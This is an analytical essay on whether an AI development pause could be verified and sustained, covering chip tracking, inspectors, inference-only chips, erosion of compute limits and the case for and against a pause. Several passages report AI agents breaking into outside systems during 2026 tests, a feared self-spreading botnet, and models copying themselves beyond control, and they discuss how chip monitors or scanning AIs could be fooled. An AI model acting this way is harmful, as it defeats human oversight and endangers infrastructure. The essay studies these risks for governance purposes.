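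An EUV machine costs about $400 million, according to *AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong. Fithian and two co-authors write in Mint that it travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so governments could easily track each one. A country that wanted its own supply would have to reproduce the machines, including their optics and lasers, as well as the factories. China has come closest. Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the country can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign parts.

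Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Members of an agreement would normally refuse to send chips or chip-making equipment anywhere else, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. They think this would work today, that a handful of governments could still halt production if the tracking failed, and that nobody could secretly build a factory capable of making frontier chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, but lists a speculative risk that somebody will invent a way to make AI chips without giant factories.

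This assessment by Koopmanschap and Barten covers only the technology, not the legal, commercial and political obstacles. Some of the largest of these are in China, where firms such as SMIC make advanced chips. The Chinese government would have to let foreign inspectors into factories that it has supported so that China can do without foreign suppliers.

Governments could start by improving the checks that go with export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that would take about a year to put in place. They would show whether chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer or renter is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The Commerce Department, the exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking. The same methods could help monitor an international agreement, but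 checks on exports miss the chips that China makes for itself and those that never leave the United States.

### Finding the chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. A hidden stock of 1 million would be about ten times what GPT-6 Astra needed. Epoch AI also located the buildings that house about 3 million chips, though it looked only for large sites.

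Most owners would declare their chips at the start of an agreement, and inspectors would have to search for undeclared chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Analysts recognise these sites mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

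Small sites matter more when the compute limit is low. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, 10,000 chips would need just over four years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run, but only about 28 hours to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Satellites are a good safeguard for a pause that covers only new frontier models, but not for a treaty with a limit that low. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other checks do.

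Financial records can supply some of the missing evidence. Fithian points out that a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will report it to the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. Such records are good evidence about private companies but almost useless for detecting chips that a government is hiding. To find those, inspectors would have to depend on intelligence agencies and informants.

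### Checking what declared chips are doing

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which every chip sits in a monitored building. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the equipment, while meters outside the chips record power use and network traffic. The meters are useful because training and inference make different demands on the network. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that chips training a model together must share their results after each step before any can begin the next. Chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups, each on its own requests.

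Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the recorded work and see whether they get the same output. Suppose a company logs a million tasks a day and 1% of the entries are false. If inspectors repeat 500 randomly chosen tasks, the chance that they miss every false entry is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

Work that the company left out of the log is harder to catch. Inspectors would have to compare the logged work with what the chips could have done in that time. If the log for a site with 500,000 chips accounted for 80% of the capacity, the equivalent of 100,000 chips would be unexplained, and GPT-6 Astra needed about that many. Power readings would help show whether that capacity had been idle.

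Inference-only verification aims to show that chips only ran permitted models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes it from checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training is probably harder but lets some training continue. A policy plan called AI 2040 recommends starting with inference-only checks, and Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on them. Lui's warning seems right, since inspectors couldn't police the exemptions in Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, without examining the exempted training.

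Koopmanschap and Barten consider their scheme technically sufficient because inspectors who remain unsure whether a data centre is complying can have its power cut. The methods that would make such power cuts unnecessary still need development. They include cryptographic proofs of what a company trained, licences that stop a chip from working unless an authority renews them, and monitoring devices built into new chips. Nobody yet knows whether external meters can monitor every older chip that lacks such devices.

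The United States could use a simpler method for a pause of its own. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August 2026 that companies could be made to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers until better rules were ready. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable and 19% on serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive phase of recursive self-improvement by a year. The cap would slow development rather than pause it, but auditors could use the same figures to confirm that training had stopped.

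### Inspectors and state secrets

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for better tools. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. They could check whether the jobs using the most compute were capabilities research, and limit how long AI agents worked autonomously. The arrangement resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, except that some inspectors would work for a rival state.

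A Chinese inspector who read Anthropic's work logs could learn a lot about how the company trains its models, and an American inspector could do the same at DeepSeek. Each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, with good reason. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology for cases like this, where the parties distrust each other. AI Frontiers is probably right that human inspectors could detect a large training run today, but it is harder to say whether either government would accept the loss of secrets.

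Military data centres are the most difficult case, because neither side would want to admit the other's inspectors. But exempting 1% of the world's frontier AI chips would leave about 200,000 unchecked, enough to train a model like GPT-6 Astra. The two governments would have to limit secret sites to far fewer chips than that, or let inspectors count the chips and measure their power use without seeing what they are running.

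### Watching researchers

During a halt to training, people could keep looking for better methods, and chip inspectors would see little of that work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight such chips could perform in a day and a half. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

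Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need many more chips to learn whether an idea works at full scale. A ban would also deter most people. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Automation could undo much of this reduction, because AI systems that do research are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. However, inspectors would face fewer legal objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people.

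Scher lists 28 ways to enforce research limits. At a known developer, full-time auditors would watch the daily work, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The auditors could review research plans in advance and oversee monitoring software on employees' computers. Several employees from different divisions might have to regularly sign statements that nobody was doing forbidden research. An AI could also scan the company's code and experiment logs and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to be sure that it scanned all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

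Finding secret projects requires other methods. Whistleblowers could receive asylum for themselves and their families, and rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could interview researchers, or search offices and computers with a warrant from an international judge. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member state request a short-notice inspection of another member, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever requested one, so a similar power over AI laboratories might also go unused.

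A six-month pause could do without most of these measures, but a pause lasting years could not.

### The hardwired pause

The ten-year pause that Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed in October 2026 relies on manufacturing inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, call it a "hardwired pause" because it would build the restriction into the chips. Until enough new chips were available, governments would register the old ones and check that nobody was training on them. Owners would then retire the old chips as the new ones arrived. Some training-capable chips would remain at internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could run declared projects in the open.

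During inference, a chip combines the input with the model's weights, layer after layer, until it has a prediction. Training begins the same way, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights. The chip therefore has to keep intermediate results from the layers, write new weights into memory and exchange adjustments with other chips. Inference and training both need multiplication, so a chip designed only for inference can't leave it out. A designer could instead hinder training by obstructing the backward calculation, making the weights impossible to overwrite or restricting communication between chips.

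Allowing only slow connections between small groups of chips would cripple ordinary frontier training but hardly affect most inference. At every training step, the chips have to combine adjustments to the model's parameters, which total 2 terabytes for a model with 1 trillion parameters if each adjustment takes two bytes. An answer to a user may take only a few kilobytes. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the restriction, and Scher gives decentralised training as an example of research that an agreement might prohibit because it endangers verification.

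The strictest design fixes an approved model's weights in the chip's circuits. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* reports that AMD has bought Taalas, a pioneer of specialised inference chips, and that Google has an internal chip called Frozen v2 that hardwires part of the design of its Gemini models. Such chips have had limited appeal because developers replace frontier models often. During a pause on new models, a chip made for an existing model would stay useful for much longer.

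Eichengreen and colleagues think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Anyone evading it would have to disguise the work of hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well beyond today's frontier models. States would also know that they could gain quickly from cheating but lose more later if the agreement collapsed.

Unlike other designs for a pause, a hardwired one would shrink the stock of chips that can train AI models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that if compute kept growing during a verified pause between the United States and China, a secret project would need less and less time to match the most advanced models built before the pause. A country with 100,000 suitable chips would take about five months to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run, but with 1 million it would take about two weeks. Inspectors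 could easily need more than two weeks to prove a violation. A hardwired pause would give them more time as old chips left service.

### Old chips, new factories and reinforcement learning

The existing stock of chips is the most serious problem for the hardwired pause. About 20 million chips capable of training AI would already be in use when the plan began, so in its first years it would depend on the same counts and inspections as any other pause. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not keep to the pause without a sufficiently complete census of chips. Fithian told Nautilus that the verification tools would probably take some time to become "really solid".

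Replacing the old chips could take years. The blog post *AI baked into silicon* reports that Taalas can adapt its chip design to a new model in about two months, because it changes only two of roughly 100 metal layers. Making enough chips to supply the whole market would take much longer. If factories made, say, 5 million inference-only chips a year, they would need four years to match today's stock one for one. Fewer might be enough, because specialised chips handle inference more efficiently.

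Part of reinforcement learning (RL) can run on inference-only chips, because generating attempts is a form of inference and only learning from them needs a training-capable chip. By the earlier count of two operations for generating and six for learning, that part is a quarter of the work. If a developer generated ten attempts for each one it used, the share would be 20 operations out of 26, or 77%. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) stresses that the effect of inference on governance depends on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train models.

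Fixed weights would partly solve this. RL usually works best when the attempts come from the latest version of the model, and a hardwired chip can run only the version in its circuits. A programmable chip that accepted only approved models would have the same effect. If it ran any model, developers could generate attempts on it and do the learning on a much smaller number of old chips. The approval rule is therefore as important as the missing operations. But it raises the problem of secrecy again, since an army might refuse to submit its models to an international body. It would also protect the developers of approved models from new competitors, and Eichengreen and colleagues warn that these developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

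### What could work by the end of 2027

Governments could have some of these checks in place within the year if they started early.

| Check | Could it operate by the end of 2027? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside American companies | Yes, Anthropic has already admitted some | How much they may see |
| Audited accounts of how companies use compute | Yes, if companies agree or a law requires them | Deciding what counts as capabilities research |
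| Location and user checks on exported chips | Probably, if work begins by January | They cover only exports |
| American and Chinese inspectors in each other's companies | Technically yes | Trade and military secrets |
| A register of AI chips | For most large sites | Small sites and unknown owners |
| Monitoring of research | In part, at known developers | Tiny experiments and secret projects |
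| Inference-only chips in place of the old stock | No | Years of production |

Evaluators and auditors could confirm a pause by a single company, a coordinated pause among several, or a national pause in the United States, because a few companies run most of the large training and the government could demand their records. A short international pause on training runs at least as large as GPT-6 Astra's could also be checked, if the United States and China both declare their big data centres and admit inspectors. The checks would be crude, and a government willing to hide 100,000 chips might go undetected for some months. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so a secret Chinese project of that size would use a noticeable share of the country's chips.

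In 2027, governments could not reliably enforce a hardwired pause or a treaty with limits as low as those in Scher and colleagues' draft. They could use the year to count their chips and commission designs for inference-only chips. Holliday told Nautilus that finding the political will may be the hardest part, and that this could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure.

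## How long a pause could hold

Even if inspectors can check a pause in its first six months, checking it becomes harder every year after that. Better training methods weaken any fixed compute limit, and a government that wants to cheat will have more chips unless the agreement restricts chip production. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a hardwired pause to last a decade or more, but they assume such a restriction.

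### How fast a compute limit weakens

Suppose a dangerous model would need k times as much compute as the limit allows, and the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor of g each year. Developers could train the dangerous model within the limit after

years = ln k / ln g

If k is 10 and g is 3, that is 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for a moratorium, warned that a compute threshold could become unworkable for this reason.

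Researchers disagree widely about g. The usual source for a threefold gain is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. In 2025 Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability, by an average of 0.168 points across the three. Frontier models gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain, which is equivalent to compute efficiency rising by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the second Llama generation alone implies a factor of four and the third implies twenty, and the full range runs from no gain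 to a factor of fifty.

The highest estimates come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For several capability levels, Scher found the least compute anyone had used to reach each one and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was nearly sixtyfold. Individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, so the average is fragile, and Scher's overall guess is twentyfold. One commenter thought this too high because developers tune newer models to the tests, but still predicted a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year.

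The table applies the formula to two gaps. The first is tenfold, which is also the gap between the 100,000 chips GPT-6 Astra probably needed and the 10,000 a builder might hide from satellites. The second is the 6,250-fold gap between 100,000 chips and the 16 that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave unmonitored.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Years to close a tenfold gap | Years until 16 chips could do the work of 100,000 |
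|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 16× | Scher's median | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 0.6 | 2.1 |

A limit would probably weaken more slowly than Scher's rates imply. He measured catch-up, in which developers reproduce a capability that somebody else already has. Those developers know the capability is possible, and they can train on the older model's answers. A developer trying to go beyond the frontier during a pause would have no stronger model to copy.

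In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At his best-guess rate, a tenfold gap would close in one year. At every rate in the table, a six-month pause would end before the gap closed. A pause of several years, however, would need a limit that fell over time.

A violator could shorten these times by adding chips. If its hidden stock of chips grew fourfold a year while efficiency improved threefold, its effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, and it would close a tenfold gap in 11 months instead of 25.

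### Progress without frontier experiments

All these rates come from years in which developers were training ever larger models, and they might fall if the largest runs stopped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Most of the historical gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. If future gains also grow with scale, a compute limit would reduce their value and make them harder to discover, because a method that saves a lot of compute in large runs can save little in a small test.

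The evidence for this is thin. The largest experiments used 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models rest on extrapolating to 10^23. *Algorithmic progress in language models* earlier found the effect of scale negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

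Other research gives conflicting answers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, which implies no progress if compute stops growing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that some advances don't depend on compute, and that DeepSeek-V3 came close to the frontier despite limited hardware.

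Scher's evidence on small experiments comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogued 36 innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took almost no computation, though testing them could require many chips. For the rest, the compute used in experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft would normally allow for a training run. Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out failures and many later full-scale tests.

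Better data may matter more for efficiency than better algorithms. Ho thinks it explains much of the measured gain, and developers increasingly use existing models to write training data. Writing this data is inference, which most proposed pauses would allow. Efficiency would therefore probably improve more slowly during a pause, but would not stop improving unless governments also restricted research.

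### When cooperation stops paying

A pause can also end because checking it stops being worthwhile for one of the governments. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a single-author working paper from November 2026. The paper is too new for other economists to have tested it much. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code, and checked the output.

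In Gan's example, a follower starts six months behind a leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so if the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six.

Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover a secret advance and restart its own programme. Both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

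Gan gives each country the same illustrative payoffs: 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1.0 for an open race, 3.2 for a secret advance that the other fails to answer, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. Suppose inspectors would detect a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). A cheat that they catch in time ends up in the open race, so cheating is worth

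1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

This is no better than the 2.5 from pausing if mw is at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383, so monitoring, m, must be at least 0.383 / w.

Each country must also be willing to pay for that monitoring, which costs it 27m. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Cooperation is possible only while the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause:

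0.383 / w ≤ 0.0556

The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months long. It falls below that in month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
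| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never possible |
| A secret advance by the leader also gets faster as compute grows, and is decisive after 12 months' normal progress | 12.4 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The final climb to superhuman AI takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |

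Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs, and small changes to the other inputs move the date by a year or more. The example also begins once AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and a pause in 2027 might begin before then. China has a small share of the world's chips, so it resembles Gan's follower more than an equal, which favours the later dates.

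Deterrence is also a very low standard. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would succeed 68% of the time, and cheating is not worthwhile only because the consequences of failure, the other 32% of the time, are severe enough. Governments worried about losing control of the world's most powerful technology would surely want better odds. Reducing the chance of success to 50% would take a detection rate of ln 2 / 12, or 0.058 a month, at the start of the pause. That is already slightly more than either country would pay for.

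However, the example may exaggerate what a cheat could gain. Gan treats overtaking the frozen frontier as decisive, but in the same simulation the leader still reaches superhuman AI first after its scheduled restart. The follower benefits from its secret advance only if it can use its temporary lead, for instance in a war or a negotiation.

The shrinking window is more credible than any particular date, and an agreement that also limited the growth of compute would last longer.

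### What governments could not undo

Barnett's later paper, *The Closing Window*, examines 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Cheats fool the chip monitors; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; scattered small clusters can train large models; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
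| Almost impossible to reverse | Training becomes much more efficient; new approaches make compute limits obsolete; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one; autonomous AI models spread |

Most of the reversible losses are political. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, and companies that gain influence can later lose it. If nobody trusted the chip monitors, governments could still cut power to the chips, though people would then lose access to existing models too.

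A more efficient training method could weaken a pause, and governments couldn't take it back once researchers had published it. A new approach could weaken the pause suddenly, and so could letting models reason for longer, if that made permitted models dangerous.

A finished model is almost as hard to remove. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training normally leaves copies on many machines. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival. Training a frontier model may take 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once a model exists, inspectors would have to watch far more places. If the model could copy itself to new computers, even shutting down the internet might not stop it.

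The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. The distinction between political and technical losses still seems sound. Barnett is sometimes more pessimistic in the text than in the table, warning that if chips spread widely enough, this might be irreversible in practice.

### Starting in 2027 or later

Barnett's argument favours acting early. He considers the main obstacles to an international pause in 2027, such as distrust and unwillingness to admit inspectors, to be reversible, whereas waiting makes the irreversible losses more likely. He adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments that wait for a clear signal may act too late. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that 2027 is the last chance, because campaigners could have made the same argument in 2023 and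 could make it again in 2029.

The limit would have to fall over time to give the same protection. Suppose a limit of 10^27 FLOP would be low enough in January 2027. With threefold annual gains, the equivalent limit in January 2029 would be about 1.1 × 10^26. With tenfold gains, it would be 10^25. A run of that size would cost about $5.6 million at the illustrative chip prices used earlier, so a rule meant for a handful of companies would also cover well-funded start-ups.

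The opposing view is that verification also improves with time. Barnett says today's methods for monitoring chips need to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and a pause that started before they were ready would rely on intrusive inspections. In Gan's example, monitoring costs would have to fall by only about 17% to keep cooperation possible in month 24. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 but do not pause frontier development until 2035, which allows much more time for preparation.

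Gan's model probably understates how hard it will be for verification to keep up. It holds the difficulty of inspection constant, but the clusters that inspectors have to find will keep getting smaller. Better monitoring will also be developed only if somebody pays for it, whereas companies will pay for more efficient training anyway.

Governments can prepare in 2027 for a later pause without stopping any training. Barnett suggests requiring location trackers in new AI chips, steering small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips, and keeping chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. These steps would make a pause easier to check, but they would do little to slow improvements in training methods before then.

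## The arguments for and against

Whether governments should want a pause is a separate question from whether they could enforce one. The case for a pause rests on five premises:

1. Continued development carries a material risk of catastrophe.
2. More time would lower that risk.
3. People would use the time well.
4. Enough developers would comply.
5. The gain would exceed the cost.

Critics of a pause reject different premises. President Trump and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen focus on the fourth because they expect a country that slows down to lose to China. Amodei accepts the first two and wants to slow down, but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) questions the fifth, arguing that people alive today would usually benefit from a delay of no more than a few years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must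 Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause as soon as possible and thinks Amodei's pacing is much too weak. Sanders and Casar, who want to ban superintelligence, also think the pacing is much too weak.

### Is there a material risk of catastrophe?

The best evidence for a pause is that AI agents broke into outside systems during tests at several companies in 2026. Amodei fears that a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could take over the internet as early as March 2027. Such a takeover could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some insiders fear much worse. An Anthropic engineer who resigned puts the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the decade above 10%, according to the Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*.

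The evidence gets weaker as the predicted harm gets larger. The break-ins happened, and someone who sees unreleased models extrapolated from them to predict the botnet. The extinction figure is a personal judgement that other people can't check.

Opponents of a pause point to past warnings about AI that did not come true. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive. The article also calls on Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who accuses AI companies of "gambling with our lives", to say which decisions endangered people and what evidence there is of the danger. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), also cites GPT-2 but accepts that Anthropic may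 be right this time.

The GPT-2 episode is a fair reason to discount Amodei's predictions, but only somewhat. In 2019 OpenAI feared spam and fake news rather than loss of control, and Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, so he hasn't raised the same alarm over every model. He notes that in four years AI has gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. After such a large change, the harmlessness of older models is weak evidence about the next ones. The demand for specifics is reasonable, and supporters can meet it much better for cyberattacks than for extinction.

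In his November essay, Amodei says he thinks the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it, and never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely. Even if careful developers can build AI safely, the overall risk also depends on the least careful developer, which is a reason to prefer rules that bind everyone.

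### Would more time lower the risk?

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough for researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Both are guessing, because nobody has measured how quickly alignment work reduces the risk.

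A short pause could be worthwhile even if Lifland is right. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people is 20%, and each year of work removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. After ten years the risk would still be about 12%, which is not very small. But the first year would lower it by one percentage point, which is equivalent to saving 80 million lives in expectation.

Bostrom points out that a pause also prolongs the world's exposure to threats that more advanced AI might have helped to control, whether they come from existing AI or elsewhere. A better model might, for example, design defences against an engineered virus. Supporters of a pause reply that people could rely on such a model only if it were safe, which is the point in dispute. Developers can also use existing models for defence during a pause.

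### Does safety research need newer models?

The company pauses of 2026 gave OpenAI and Anthropic time to repair weaknesses in their systems. But the repairs were mostly security engineering, which a company with enough staff can do without postponing a training run. Neither company has shown a comparable advance in alignment. According to The Indian Express, Amodei would use a longer slowdown partly for work on alignment, interpretability and testing.

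Bostrom thinks much of the best safety research can't be done until the dangerous system has been built. Until then, researchers can study only weaker models and don't know which methods the final system will use. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and several years at roughly the rate before the system existed. After that, progress would be very slow.

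If Bostrom is right, a pause in 2027 may come too early. For example, if a year of work on weaker models cut a 20% risk to 19%, but six months of work on the finished system cut it to about 13%, the later pause would achieve far more in half the time. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the advanced system quickly and then hold back before deploying it widely. Anthropic's delay does the opposite, since it comes before the model exists. The company's 14-day wait after training fits his argument better, though it is very short.

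Amodei answers that today's models already give researchers plenty to study. A late pause also requires someone to recognise the right moment and have the power to stop development. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a system can do harm during internal testing, which is when Bostrom would want researchers to study it. If AI were doing most AI research by then, the time between a manageable system and an unmanageable one might be too short to arrange a pause.

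An early pause could serve as practice for a later one, because governments would have to appoint inspectors and count chips. But Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. A short pause with a specific purpose, such as securing model weights, would carry less of that risk than a long one with a vague purpose.

### Stored-up compute

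A pause on training doesn't by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods, so when it ends, developers could start a much larger training run than any before it. Critics call this an overhang, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire.

Suppose developers' effective compute (the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently they can use them) normally grows twelvefold a year, with fourfold growth in chips and a threefold gain in efficiency. Suppose also that a dangerous model would need 100 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Without a pause, developers would reach that level in ln 100 / ln 12 = 1.85 years, or about 22 months. The table shows what a one-year pause would change, ignoring the time the run itself takes.

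| During a one-year pause, effective compute | Dangerous model possible after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| keeps growing twelvefold a year | 22 months | None |
| grows at half the usual rate (about 3.5-fold) | 28 months | 6 months |
| stays the same | 34 months | 12 months |

In the worst case, the pause would gain no time. The first training run after it would be twelve times larger than the last one before it, bringing developers to where they would have been without the pause. But they would have less experience, because nobody would have seen the models in between or learned from their failures.

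This is a strong objection to a short halt that covers only training. The hardwired pause answers it because, as Mint argues, nobody could use the retired chips to restart the race. Governments could also lift the limit in stages. If they let the largest training run triple in size every six months after the pause, a twelvefold increase would take more than a year, and developers could study a model at each stage.

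Developers would probably also buy fewer chips during a pause, since they would have less use for them. The size of the drop would depend on demand for inference, which uses many of the same chips. The half-speed row is therefore more plausible than either extreme. On that assumption, a one-year pause without controls on chips would gain perhaps six months.

### Would China or a less careful company take the lead?

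Estimates of the American lead over China range from about six months to a year, and the margins between American companies are smaller. While Anthropic was holding back new models, Google kept releasing them. Freedom Bunker reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, and that Google employee Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

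Influential people have warned for years about losing to China in AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Andreessen as calling a Chinese victory in AI the technology's greatest risk, and argues that this story serves the industry. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

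Anthropic makes a more careful version of the argument in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, which says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company doesn't oppose a verified joint pause, but laboratories in several countries would have to take part, according to Fudan University's account of Anthropic's June essay.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that a slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, the country that built it might not be able to control it. This weakens the claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive. But the argument does little to justify a long American pause if Chinese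 developers would build superintelligence during it.

A unilateral pause can safely last only about as long as the lead over Chinese developers, though they might slow down without a leader to learn from, as the follower does in Gan's model.

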